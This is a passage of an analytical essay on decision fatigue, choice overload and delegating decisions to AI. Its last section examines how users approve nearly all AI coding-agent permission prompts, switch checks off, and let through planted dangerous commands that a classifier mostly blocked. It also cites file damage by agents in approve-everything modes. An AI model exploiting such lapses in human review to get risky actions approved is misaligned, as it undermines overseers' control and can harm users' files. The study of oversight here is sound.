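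A fairly inexpensive replication could distinguish between these possibilities. It would need about 175 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.30, and far fewer if the effect were as large as the 2008 experiments suggested. To inform decisions about using AI, it should include one group that makes its own choices, one that accepts choices made by software, and one that reviews them.

The limited-resource view gives a reason to expect small choices to have little effect. If choosing draws on the same resource as other acts of self-control, and 5 minutes of writing without two common letters barely affects what people do next, picking a restaurant is unlikely to do more. Hours of difficult decisions could still have an effect, as half an hour of controlling eye movements did, but these experiments cannot show whether they do.

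## Do people who decide all day decide worse? The field evidence

Judges, doctors and nurses make decisions for hours at a time, and researchers using court and hospital records have often found that those decisions change as the day goes on. It is much harder to show that the work of deciding caused the change.

### The parole study

The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. Most concerned parole, and the rest smaller requests, such as removing a tracking device. A judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and lunch divided the day into three sessions.

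Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break. Every judge was more likely to rule in a prisoner's favour at the start than at the end. The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the seriousness of the crime, the time served, earlier prison terms and whether a rehabilitation programme was available.

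Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated rulings wear judges down, so they increasingly choose the easier option of leaving things as they are. Refusing did seem to take less work. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average and favourable ones 7.4, and the written verdicts averaged 47 and 90 words. The number of cases a judge had heard also predicted rulings better than elapsed time did. This may mean that the number of decisions matters more than the time spent, but the two rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate.

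The researchers acknowledged that they could not tell whether rest or food made the difference, because every break included a meal, and that they had not measured the judges' mood or mental resources. Other writers have been less careful. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, notes that the study has well over a thousand citations and that writers on AI in law often use it to answer worries about biased algorithms, arguing that software could hardly be worse than judges who keep people in prison out of hunger.

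### Were the later cases different?

The tiredness explanation works only if the cases at the end of a session resemble those at the start. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard argued in a published reply that the cases differ. They interviewed people involved in the hearings, including a judge, and learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. These prisoners win parole less often, so approvals would fall during a session even if judges never tired. Lawyers with several clients could also present their strongest case first.

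Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer, but Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not report how much smaller it became. Danziger's team also denied that cases were grouped by prison, although they knew which prison the prisoners came from on only five of the 50 days.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that ordinary time management could produce a similar decline even if cases arrived in random order. A judge who wants to stop for lunch at a certain time, and can roughly guess from the paperwork how long the next case will take, will leave a long case until after the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so most of the cases heard just before lunch will end in refusal, and the postponed case, which is more likely to succeed, will open the next session.

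Glöckner simulated such a judge, using the ruling times from the original study and its overall approval rate of 36%. With five minutes left in a session, 12% of the favourable cases would still fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The share of favourable rulings among the cases that fit is therefore:

(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%

The approval rate falls from 36% to 13% even though the judge decides every case on its merits. Over whole sessions, the simulated decline was similar in shape and size to the real decline.

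This explanation works only if judges can guess how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues say that judges received no details until the prisoner appeared. When Glöckner removed judges' ability to guess, the decline disappeared. It came back when Glöckner made each ruling depend slightly on the previous one and dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done in their main graph. Sessions are more likely to run out of time during long cases, which are more often approvals, so dropping the last cases removes more approvals than refusals.

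The size of the effect is suspicious too. Glöckner calculates that a fall from 65% to 5% equals a d of 1.96, about three times the average that researchers once reported for ego depletion. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argues in Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges* that no psychological mechanism could be that strong and that researchers should stop citing the finding. That goes a little far, because something else may have inflated a smaller, real effect.

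Newer data from the same setting suggest that this is what happened. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) collected another 804 parole rulings and found that the approval rate fell from about 60% to 30% as a session went on. As critics had argued, prisoners heard later were less likely to have a lawyer, but the other characteristics the researchers checked did not vary reliably with hearing order. After they accounted for these differences, each later place in the queue lowered the chance of parole by 1.4 percentage points, or about 14 points over ten cases. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that time management was the main cause.

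Two of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication. The two papers also describe the order of cases differently. In the 2011 account it depended mainly on when lawyers arrived, while in 2025 the researchers reported that officials said the prison service had set it at random. Some decline probably occurred in these hearings, but Meier and colleagues accept that hunger or a worsening mood could explain it as well as tiredness from deciding.

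### Other courts

Studies of other courts have found smaller or different patterns. *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) examined hearings in a large city where judges decide whether to release people before trial. Release rates fell modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner. If food or rest restored the judges, the rates should have risen after meal breaks, but they did not.

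A smaller study, *Tired Judges?* (2022), relied on courtroom observers. It covered 284 cases before two judges, according to *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* (Choudhury and Saravanan, 2026). Case order and session length were related to how much bail each judge set, but to only one judge's engagement.

Asylum judges show the reverse of the parole pattern. Meier and colleagues cite research by Plonsky and others in which judges who heard up to five cases a day were less likely to grant asylum to the earlier applicants. This shows that the order of cases can affect rulings for reasons other than fatigue, such as the contrast between one case and the next. It doesn't refute decision fatigue, because five cases may be too few to tire anyone.

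### Nurses, surgeons and family doctors

Much of the recent research concerns health care. *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019) analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses at NHS 24, Scotland's medical helpline. The odds that a nurse would refer a caller to another health professional the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break. From just after one break to just before the next, the odds rose by 49% on average. A nurse who referred half of callers just after a break would therefore refer about 60% just before the next one.

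Neither the total number of calls nor the hours since the start of the shift made a detectable difference. If tiredness explains the result, it builds up within a few hours and a short break removes it. The result doesn't support the idea that people start the day with a supply of good decisions and have fewer left by evening.

A 2019 Linköping University study covered 848 appointments with eight orthopaedic surgeons in Sweden. The surgeons booked an operation for 40.2% of the patients they saw early in a shift and 21.7% of those near the end. Booking an operation means filling in a separate record and sometimes arranging tests, so a tired surgeon might avoid it.

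Earlier studies had found that doctors prescribe more antibiotics later in the day. In *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024) tested whether prescribing of antibiotics and four other types of drug changed over the day, using 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian family doctors. They reasoned that it is easier to prescribe an antibiotic than to explain to a patient why it won't help, and that with drugs that prevent future illness, such as statins, it is easier not to raise the subject.

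Over 15 consultations, roughly an average day, the odds of prescribing an antibiotic rose by 8.7%, an increase of about one percentage point from the average rate of 12.1%. The odds fell by 22% for statins and 25% for osteoporosis drugs. These results also appeared in a second sample from a decade earlier. Opioid prescriptions were predicted to rise but did not. Prescriptions for benzodiazepines, which doctors use for anxiety and insomnia, fell in one sample and did not change in the other.

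### How a false pattern can arise

All these studies assume that tired people choose the easier option, but the researchers have to decide which option that is.

| Professionals | Change as work went on | Option assumed to be easier |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli parole judges | Fewer requests granted | Refusing |
| Scottish helpline nurses | More same-day referrals | Referring the caller |
| Swedish surgeons | Fewer operations booked | Not operating |
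| Australian family doctors | More antibiotics | Prescribing |
| Australian family doctors | Fewer statins and osteoporosis drugs | Not prescribing |

Each assumption is reasonable, but a researcher who is free to choose among them could explain almost any change after seeing it. If the Scottish nurses had referred fewer callers late in the day, a researcher could have said that they were too tired to arrange the referrals. Opioid prescriptions did not rise in Australia, which Maier and colleagues had not predicted. They suggested afterwards that strict rules there may make prescribing opioids the exception instead of the easy choice, and they may be right.

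Researchers can also choose how to measure tiredness, and have used time of day, hours into a shift, number of cases and time since the last break. The Scottish nurses' decisions changed with only some of these measures, so a different measure could have led to the opposite conclusion.

Professionals may also see different kinds of cases at different times of day, a problem known as case mix. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics to 30% of patients with urgent same-day appointments and 6% of those who booked in advance. If urgent patients make up 20% of appointments in the morning and 40% in the afternoon, the antibiotic rate rises from 10.8% to 15.6%, even though the doctor treats each kind of patient the same way all day. Statin prescriptions would fall over the same period if doctors mostly discuss prevention at booked appointments. The Australian records did not show which appointments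 were urgent, so case mix could explain part or all of both results.

The timing of the Australian change also fits poorly with accumulating fatigue. The largest increase in antibiotic prescribing came between the first five patients and the next five, when the doctors had barely started work.

A sound test therefore needs to compare tired and rested people deciding similar cases at the same time of day. The researchers should preregister their measure of tiredness and the change they expect. Ideally, the decisions would also have right answers, because decisions can change without getting worse. For example, the English specialists who examined mammograms recalled fewer women the longer they worked without a break, but found cancers at the same rate.

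Financial forecasts do have a right answer. Choudhury and Saravanan summarise a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, in which analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. However, the analysts dealt with important companies first, so they may have put less work into the later forecasts for reasons other than fatigue.

### The Swedish test

*No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, by Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, meets most of these conditions. It is a registered report, so the journal accepted the plan before the researchers had access to the data. Two of them, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, had also worked on the study of surgeons, which supported the idea they were now testing.

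They chose Sweden's telephone medical advice service, 1177, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, from "wait" to "immediately". They first explored 203,100 older ratings to find fair comparisons, then tested their predictions on new data covering 231,076 calls and 174 nurses.

The main comparison was between nurses on the morning and afternoon shifts in the early afternoon, when the shifts overlap. Calls reach the available nurses in a nearly random order, so both groups get similar calls. Most nurses work morning shifts on some days and afternoon shifts on others. During the overlap, nurses on the morning shift had on average been at work for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been there for just over half an hour and taken about four.

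The other comparison was between calls taken before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes. It included only busy periods, in which a nurse took at least five calls on each side of the break with no more than five minutes between calls.

The researchers reasoned that gathering information takes more effort when people are tired, so they predicted that tired nurses would more often give the rating they usually give for the caller's type of complaint. They also predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, because sending a caller to a doctor is safer than guessing and quicker than asking more questions.

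| Comparison | Prediction for tired nurses | Calls | Result (95% interval) | How many times as probable the data are with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | More of their usual ratings | 6,158 | Odds 7% higher (6% lower to 20% higher) | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Higher urgency | 9,648 | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.10) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | More of their usual ratings | 2,779 | Odds 9% lower (23% lower to 6% higher) | 26 |
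| Before a break against after | Higher urgency | 3,794 | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

The Bayes factors in the last column are all above 22 in favour of no effect. They look more decisive than they are, because Andersson and colleagues compared no effect with a very wide range of possible effects, including differences of ten points or more on an urgency scale that only runs from 0 to 4. With a range that wide, almost any result near zero will favour no effect.

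Testing specific effect sizes is more informative. The study was designed to detect a d of 0.20, about half the effect in the surgeon study. For urgency at the end of a shift, the published estimate and standard error imply that the data are roughly a million times as probable with no effect as with a d of 0.20. But they are about six times as probable with a d of 0.05 as with no effect. The study therefore gives very strong evidence against an effect of the size it was designed to detect, but it does not rule out a difference of about 0.07 points on the urgency scale, which would rarely matter to a caller.

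In the same data, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of callers at around 8 in the morning, 19.3% at around 6 in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. Different people call at night, and family doctors' surgeries are closed. A researcher who overlooked this could easily have mistaken the rise for decision fatigue. When Andersson and colleagues compared nurses who were working at the same time, the pattern almost disappeared.

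The researchers acknowledge several limits. The nurses all worked for one service and used software that guided them through callers' symptoms, which may have protected their decisions from tiredness. Nobody asked the nurses how tired they felt. The researchers inferred breaks from gaps between calls, so nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork. The researchers also tested only one idea of how fatigue affects decisions, and say that a weaker effect, or one limited to certain settings, remains possible. The study doesn't show whether the ratings were correct, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes in both directions without changing the average rating.

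The Swedish study is still better evidence than the Scottish study of very similar work, because only the Swedish researchers committed to a method before seeing the data. The Scottish study found a clear change between breaks, while the Swedish estimates for breaks point slightly in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue predicts. The studies may disagree because they measured different outcomes or because working practices differed.

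### How often researchers find an effect

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 studies, 72 of them quantitative. Of the quantitative tests, 45% showed a significant effect. The review team too found the concept poorly defined and inconsistently measured, which is notable because the team included Julia Allan, who led the Scottish study, and several researchers from the Australian one.

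The 45% figure can overstate or understate the evidence for decision fatigue. If decision fatigue did not exist and every test were sound, only about 5% of tests should be significant. But case mix can also produce significant results without any fatigue, and it does so more reliably in large samples. Some tests without a significant result, however, may have been too small to detect a real effect. Counting results also gives a study of a few hundred appointments the same weight as the Swedish one.

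Some reviewers still treat decision fatigue as established. Choudhury and Saravanan selected 23 articles and identified ten causes of it. They mention the Swedish result in their introduction, but take it as a reason to study how the effect differs between settings rather than to doubt the effect. They judged the quality of the articles with a checklist for qualitative research, which covers whether participants' voices are adequately represented but not whether tired and rested people handled similar cases.

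### What remains true of long shifts

The Swedish result applies to ordinary shifts with rest. Most shifts lasted six to eight hours and included a half-hour lunch and one or two 15-minute breaks, with an average of almost five minutes between calls. Many people get less rest. Maier and colleagues cite British surveys in which 77% of family doctors took no break during a four-hour clinic and 28% worked full days without a proper one. In laboratory studies, 30 to 40 minutes of intense, continuous effort weakened later performance. That is a reason to take missed breaks seriously, though the laboratory tasks involved no real decisions.

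Night work also makes people sleepy, which is a separate problem from decision fatigue. The Swedish night shifts lasted about ten hours, but the comparison of overlapping shifts covered only weekday afternoons. Meier and colleagues cite a study in which judges ruled more harshly when they had lost sleep because of the change to summer time. People can lose sleep without making any decisions, so such evidence supports limiting night work more than limiting the number of choices.

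Employers still have good reasons to give people breaks. Andersson and colleagues note that fatigue can harm workers even when it doesn't change their decisions, and that boredom and low motivation may need separate attention. But their results give employers little reason to assume that someone who has made 25 careful decisions since morning will make the next one much differently from a colleague who has just arrived.

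## Are everyday choices a burden that people want lifted?

Even if making decisions all day barely affects the next one, people might still find everyday choices unpleasant and want someone else to make them. Advice about decision fatigue often assumes they do and cites a very large number as support.

### Where the figure of 35,000 decisions a day comes from

The psychiatrist Lisa MacLean is one of many people who say that the average adult makes about 35,000 decisions a day. In *Beware of magic numbers* (2013), a blogger with a scientific background describes spending several hours looking for the source of a similar claim seen on social media, that people have 35,000 thoughts a day. The blogger found no study on Google Scholar, but did find an infographic promoting a decision-making app. One of the infographic's references was a blog post by a basketball coach, Cornell Thomas, who attributed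 the figure of 35,000 decisions to "a survey I read" without naming it.

Later writers attributed the 35,000 figure to more authoritative sources. Hoomans (2015), in *35,000 Decisions*, credits "various internet sources" and cites *Bad Moves*, a 2013 book by the neuropsychologist Barbara Sahakian and Jamie Nicole LaBuzetta. DW's *Nudges* (2019) attributes the figure to Sahakian but adds that the true number might be 20,000 or much higher. Curb's *Decisions, Decisions* (2019) credits researchers at Cornell University, which is probably a mix-up with a Cornell figure about food that Hoomans and PBS NC both print next to the 35,000. None of these accounts describes a study in which anyone counted decisions.

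The food figure does come from a study, but it is an estimate rather than a count. In 2007, Brian Wansink and Jeffery Sobal asked 154 people how many decisions they made about food and drink each day, and the average answer was 14.4. They then asked how many decisions people made about when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat at a typical meal. Multiplying these answers by the number of meals, snacks and drinks in a day gave 226.7. Wansink and Sobal attributed the difference to decisions people make without noticing.

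*The myth of 200 daily food decisions*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, summarises a 2025 critique that offers a simpler explanation. People tend to give higher totals when they estimate the parts separately than when they estimate the whole, so the extra 212 decisions may only reflect how the researchers asked the question.

Scripps News' *Americans second-guess 41% of their daily decisions, survey finds* reports that 2,000 American adults, asked about all their decisions, estimated an average of about 50 a day. This is also a guess, and they surely left out many small choices. But on the limited-resource view, only conscious weighing is tiring, and people are more likely to remember decisions they weighed. If 50 is roughly right, the 292 choices people made in one sitting in the 2008 experiments were nearly six days' worth.

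The same survey included a more direct question about whether choosing is a burden, and 27% of people said simple decisions often stressed them. That is a large minority, but it doesn't support advice that treats everyday choice as a problem for everyone.

### Do too many options put people off?

Choice overload is the claim that people choose less often, or are less satisfied with their choice, when they have many options. The psychologist Barry Schwartz, who popularised the idea, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that abundant choice leaves people "paralyzed", and cited a well-known study of jam.

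Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. Everyone who stopped received a coupon for a dollar off. The larger display attracted about 60% of passing shoppers and the smaller one about 40%. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another of their experiments, people who chose from 30 chocolates were less satisfied with their choice than people who chose from 6, and fewer of them accepted a box of chocolates instead of money as payment for taking part (12% compared with 48%).

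Other researchers have struggled to repeat these results. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) reports that a jam experiment with 504 people in a German supermarket found no sign of overload, and neither did laboratory experiments with chocolates and jelly beans. Its meta-analysis of 63 comparisons from 50 experiments, with 5,036 participants in total, found an average effect size of 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means that extra options did harm. Published studies found more overload than unpublished ones, and older studies more than newer ones.

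An average effect near zero could mean that the number of options never matters, or that extra options help in some situations and hurt in others. Several experiments in the meta-analysis compared two situations and found different results, which supports the second explanation.

| Items | Situation with little or no overload | d | Situation with more overload | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolates | People had already worked out what they wanted | −0.36 | People had not | 0.72 |
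| Coffee | People knew the product well | 0.09 | People did not | 0.64 |
| Pencils | One feature to compare | −0.12 | Six features | 0.81 |
| MP3 players | Four features to compare | −0.28 | Nine features | 0.54 |
| Chocolates | No time pressure | 0.08 | Time pressure | 1.21 |

No condition had more than 80 participants, and those in the time-pressure experiment had only 21 each, so the individual figures are unreliable. The overall pattern still makes sense, because someone who already knows what they want can ignore most of the options, and a larger range is more likely to include it.

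A larger meta-analysis of 99 experiments by Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) reached a similar conclusion. Overload was more likely when the decision was difficult (because of a deadline, for example), the options were hard to compare, or people were unsure of their preferences or not really committed to choosing.

Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that the usual experiments could miss real overload. Researchers normally look for people buying less from a large range than from a small one. But a large range is also more likely to include something each person likes, so without overload people should buy more. Counting everyone who walked past the smaller jam display, 12% bought a jam. If each jam had the same independent chance of appealing to a shopper, the share who would want at least one of 24 jams is:

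1 − (1 − 0.12)^(24/6) = 1 − 0.88^4 ≈ 40%

Suppose overload then drove away half of these shoppers. The store would still sell jam to 20% of them, and the usual test would detect no overload because 20% is more than 12%. The 40% figure is too high in practice, as Dean and colleagues acknowledge, because people who dislike one jam often dislike others. But the test can still miss overload whenever tastes differ.

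Dean and colleagues tested their method for detecting choice overload with options that were sums written out in words, so participants had to do arithmetic to find the best one or take a default option. Participants took the default more often when there were 12 other options than in some sets with only two or three options in total, which is strong evidence of overload. The usual comparison of averages would have missed it. The researchers deliberately chose a task likely to cause overload, so their result does not show how common it is in daily life. They think participants may have taken the default because working out every sum was not worth the trouble, as the effort-cost view would predict.

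This research supports a narrower use of AI than the advertisements suggest. If someone has to choose among forty health insurance plans by Friday and has never compared plans before, an assistant could help by cutting the list to five and leaving the decision to the user. Someone who buys the same coffee every week has no overload to relieve.

### People also value having a choice

Schwartz and Iyengar, who did most to popularize the idea of choice overload, later helped show that having too few choices is also a common problem. With Elena Reutskaja and Nathan Cheek, they surveyed more than 7,000 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States (2022). In most of these countries, people more often said they had too few options than too many. Having too few was also more strongly associated with dissatisfaction than having too many. The survey can't show that a lack of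 options caused the dissatisfaction, since difficult circumstances may cause both. But it suggests that research on American shoppers is a poor guide to what most people want.

A person can want more options without wanting to be the one who chooses, like someone who enjoys a long menu but lets a friend order. To measure the desire for control, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let people bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked how likely they thought each was to succeed. Based on those beliefs, people would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

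This could partly reflect the pleasure of backing oneself in a quiz. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) avoided this problem in an experiment. Participants stated the minimum effort they would require from a delegate before handing over a decision. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive. Participants later valued the possible payoffs from each option, presented as simple lotteries in which nobody decided anything. On average, they valued the payoffs from delegating about 17% more highly, which means they had been turning down better prospects in order to decide for themselves.

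If people value control over everyday choices as much as participants did in these two experiments, an AI assistant has to make better decisions than its user, not just equally good ones, unless it saves them time or trouble. For example, if a user's own choices would earn $100 and the user would give up 10% to stay in control, an assistant that offers an expected $105 is not worth using unless the time or trouble it saves makes up the difference. However, both experiments involved handing a decision to another person, and the decisions affected how much participants were paid. People may care much less about control when an AI makes a minor choice, such as which printer paper to buy.

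### What heavy users hand over and what they keep

People who already use AI for everyday decisions do not hand over all of them. For *Beyond Tools*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 78 people about 22 kinds of decision, from choosing a recipe to handling a conflict. They then interviewed the seven who used language models for at least 13 of the 22 kinds, including both work and private decisions, and both intuitive and analytical ones.

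These users did delegate some tasks completely, and accepted the results without looking further. One doctoral student, who described himself as "lacking energy", ranked his tasks and gave administrative work and course assignments to AI so that he could concentrate on research. He accepted that the delegated work would be worse. Advertisements for AI assistants recommend almost exactly this approach. His account shows that some people delegate for this reason, but not that his research improved.

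The users differed over which decisions they wanted to keep. One let AI plan his trips but insisted on choosing his own laptop because he was interested in electronics. Another delegated the social side of laboratory work to AI but kept the research ideas for himself. An assistant therefore can't use the size of a decision to predict whether its user wants to delegate it, since the same task, such as planning a holiday, can be a chore for one person and a pleasure for another.

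Often the users had already more or less chosen an outfit or a place to live and wanted reassurance from AI rather than a decision. Two of them consulted it about impulse purchases. One hoped it would talk her out of buying, and the other preferred it to his friends because he expected it to tell him what he wanted to hear. Both had practically decided before they asked, so neither was saving the effort of deciding.

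One student let ChatGPT choose her courses and housing when she couldn't make up her mind, but she set limits on which suggestions she would follow. She felt that her "boundaries were being invaded" and that she should be the one responsible. Even among people selected for heavy use, some felt the loss of control that the economic experiments measured, yet none of the seven planned to cut back. The interviews show some of the reasons people delegate, but with so few participants, all of them enthusiasts, they can't show how common each reason is.

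### Reasons to delegate that do not depend on tiredness

The simplest reason to delegate is to save time, and it would hold even if deciding never tired anyone. If a person spends 15 minutes choosing a restaurant, but only 2 instructing an assistant and glancing at its choice, delegating ten such decisions a week would save 130 minutes. If one of the ten goes wrong and takes an hour to fix, the person still saves 70 minutes.

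*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026), a philosophical analysis, explains why accepting an assistant's suggestion can be rational even if a better option probably exists. Searching takes time and effort, so a person should stop when the best option found so far is worth more than the likely result of searching further, given the extra effort. For example, nobody can compare every film on Netflix, but starting with films that resemble earlier favourites makes it likely that a good one will turn up quickly, and a good film now may be better than an excellent one after an hour of browsing.

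Delegation can also improve decisions when the assistant has information the user lacks. Villiger gives the example of someone deciding whether to try shellfish for the first time. An AI system can identify the risk of an allergic reaction and find an estimate of it, around 3%. It can also list restaurants the person has never heard of. The person could find this information alone, but it would take longer and they would need to know what to look for.

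According to Villiger, this benefit has limits. It is clearest for "easy" choices, in which a person could in principle rank the options. In other choices, such as between two very different careers, neither option may be better, yet the two may not be equally good. In that case, AI can help a person commit to one option but can't identify the best one, because there isn't one. Some experiences also change people in ways they can't foresee, and Villiger argues that AI can't tell them in advance what such an experience will be worth to them. This analysis suggests that AI is most useful for the everyday decisions people are usually urged to delegate, though for a different reason than the one usually given.

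Villiger assumes that the AI draws correct conclusions from its data and that users can roughly judge how accurate it is. The second assumption is doubtful, since participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted most of a chatbot's wrong answers. It is especially doubtful for people who know little about the subject, because they have the most to gain from expert help but are the least able to notice when it is bad. A first-time buyer of health insurance, for example, may welcome a list of five plans without realising that it omits the best one.

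Recommendation systems can change people's tastes as well as predict them. Villiger describes the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's argument that a recommender can become more accurate either by learning a user's tastes or by shifting those tastes towards its predictions. People tend to grow fonder of things they see repeatedly. A viewer who keeps accepting mediocre suggestions to save time may come to enjoy them, which would make the system seem better at learning the viewer's tastes than it is.

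### Does delegation help people who are short of money or time?

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher responds to critics who argued that handing mental work to machines would weaken people's minds. He argues that it could do the opposite for people who are short of something important, such as money or time. According to research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, scarcity occupies people's minds and leaves them less "bandwidth" for anything else. If an assistant took over some of the burden, they might think more clearly.

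Two studies from 2013 provided much of the support for this idea. Anandi Mani and colleagues asked shoppers in New Jersey to think about paying for a car repair, then gave them reasoning tests. Poorer shoppers did worse than richer ones when the repair was expensive but not when it was cheap. In India, sugarcane farmers did worse on similar tests before the harvest, when they were short of money, than after it.

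Later evidence is less encouraging. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to take tests shortly before or shortly after payday, and found no difference in how well they reasoned. In an earlier laboratory study, people given few guesses in a word game did worse on a later test of attention than people given many. That experiment, the scarcity study most similar to research on ego depletion, failed to replicate in a large project in 2018. When the original researchers then repeated their own experiments, they again found that scarcity led people to borrow too much, but not that it tired them. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies of scarcity, and some clearly replicated while others clearly failed.

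Like the argument from decision fatigue, Danaher's argument assumes that small burdens use up a general ability to think, and in both cases the evidence for that has held up poorly. But a less ambitious version of Danaher's argument doesn't need the assumption. A parent with two jobs may have half an hour a day for paperwork. An assistant that finds the right benefits form and fills in most of it could prevent a missed deadline, even if it didn't improve the parent's reasoning. A parent this busy would also have less time to notice a mistake in the form, so the assistant would have to be more reliable.

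### The loss of practice

In *The hidden psychological risk of outsourcing decisions to AI*, Arvai (2024) objects that people who delegate decisions lose practice at making them. Arvai, a psychologist who studies decision-making, describes three steps in a thoughtful decision: working out what the problem is and looking for information that challenges one's assumptions, comparing several options honestly, and putting off a conclusion until this work is done. None of these steps is very difficult, but they don't come naturally to most people, and an AI system that presents a finished answer gives its users no chance to practise them.

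This is a plausible worry, but Arvai offers no measurements of people's decisions before and after they started using AI. The Polish colonoscopy study found signs that doctors lost skill after their clinics introduced AI, but finding growths is a specialised visual task that they had performed many times. Two of the seven heavy users Kim and colleagues interviewed also feared that their creativity or problem-solving would decline. One of them thought it was better to focus on learning to use AI well, since its abilities would improve faster than his own.

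If Arvai's objection applies to small decisions, it also assumes, as the depletion argument does, that they affect how well people make larger ones. Advertisers assume that choosing lunch leaves a person less able to choose a mortgage, whereas the objection assumes that it helps keep the person in practice. Most people choose lunch without looking for information that challenges their assumptions, so they probably lose little by handing it over. A teenager who never plans a trip, compares prices or lives with a bad purchase could lose much more, because these are some of the first chances people get to learn from mistakes that do little harm.

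People can also use AI without losing practice at making decisions. One of the heavy users asked it to question him before he started a task so that he would think harder about it. This takes longer than accepting a finished answer, so it makes most sense for decisions the user wants to get better at.

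## Why users approve almost every request, and why the explanation matters

Delegating a task to an AI agent can create new small decisions for the user, one for each permission prompt. Nearly everything researchers know about how people answer these prompts comes from data on programmers. The largest studies come from Anthropic, which sells the agent it studied.

### What users approve and what they reject

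The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's prompts in August 2026 was up from 93% in March (*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, 2026). The rejection rate therefore fell by more than half in five months. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have made fewer requests worth rejecting.

An approval rate this high could occur even if people read every request carefully, because most requests are probably harmless. If 1 request in 200 is harmful, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will approve 99.5% of requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's public interface for developers appeared to be irreversible.

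Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched permission checks off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off, so prompts in those sessions can't have tired users into turning them off. These users may remember earlier sessions full of interruptions, but a rested person can also decide that the prompts aren't worth the trouble, as the effort-cost view would predict.

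*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents' handling of files. In 80 of them, users had turned on a mode that approves everything. The paper attributes this to decision fatigue, but it also says that users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. People can make that choice before they are tired. In 31 reports, the prompt itself was part of the problem because it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files.

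Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks, 13 times the rate for single actions. Plans give users more to react to because they describe the work in ordinary language and a bad one can waste hours. Most permission prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

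The comparison has limits. Users often reject a plan just to ask for changes, and Anthropic did not measure how many bad plans they approved. Users also tend to see plans before the work starts and prompts throughout it, so they may be fresher when they read a plan.

### The experiment with planted commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study of how often people stop a dangerous request. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, the classifier that now replaces most prompts in Claude Code.

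The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of this table can be calculated from those figures.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
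| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As the table shows, these testers would have added little as a second check. Blocking every command that either auto mode or the testers objected to would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers and auto mode tended to miss the same ones.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to how people behave at work. The testers had no files, customers or colleagues of their own to protect, and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. On the effort-cost view, having so little to lose by approving could by itself produce a low catch rate. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

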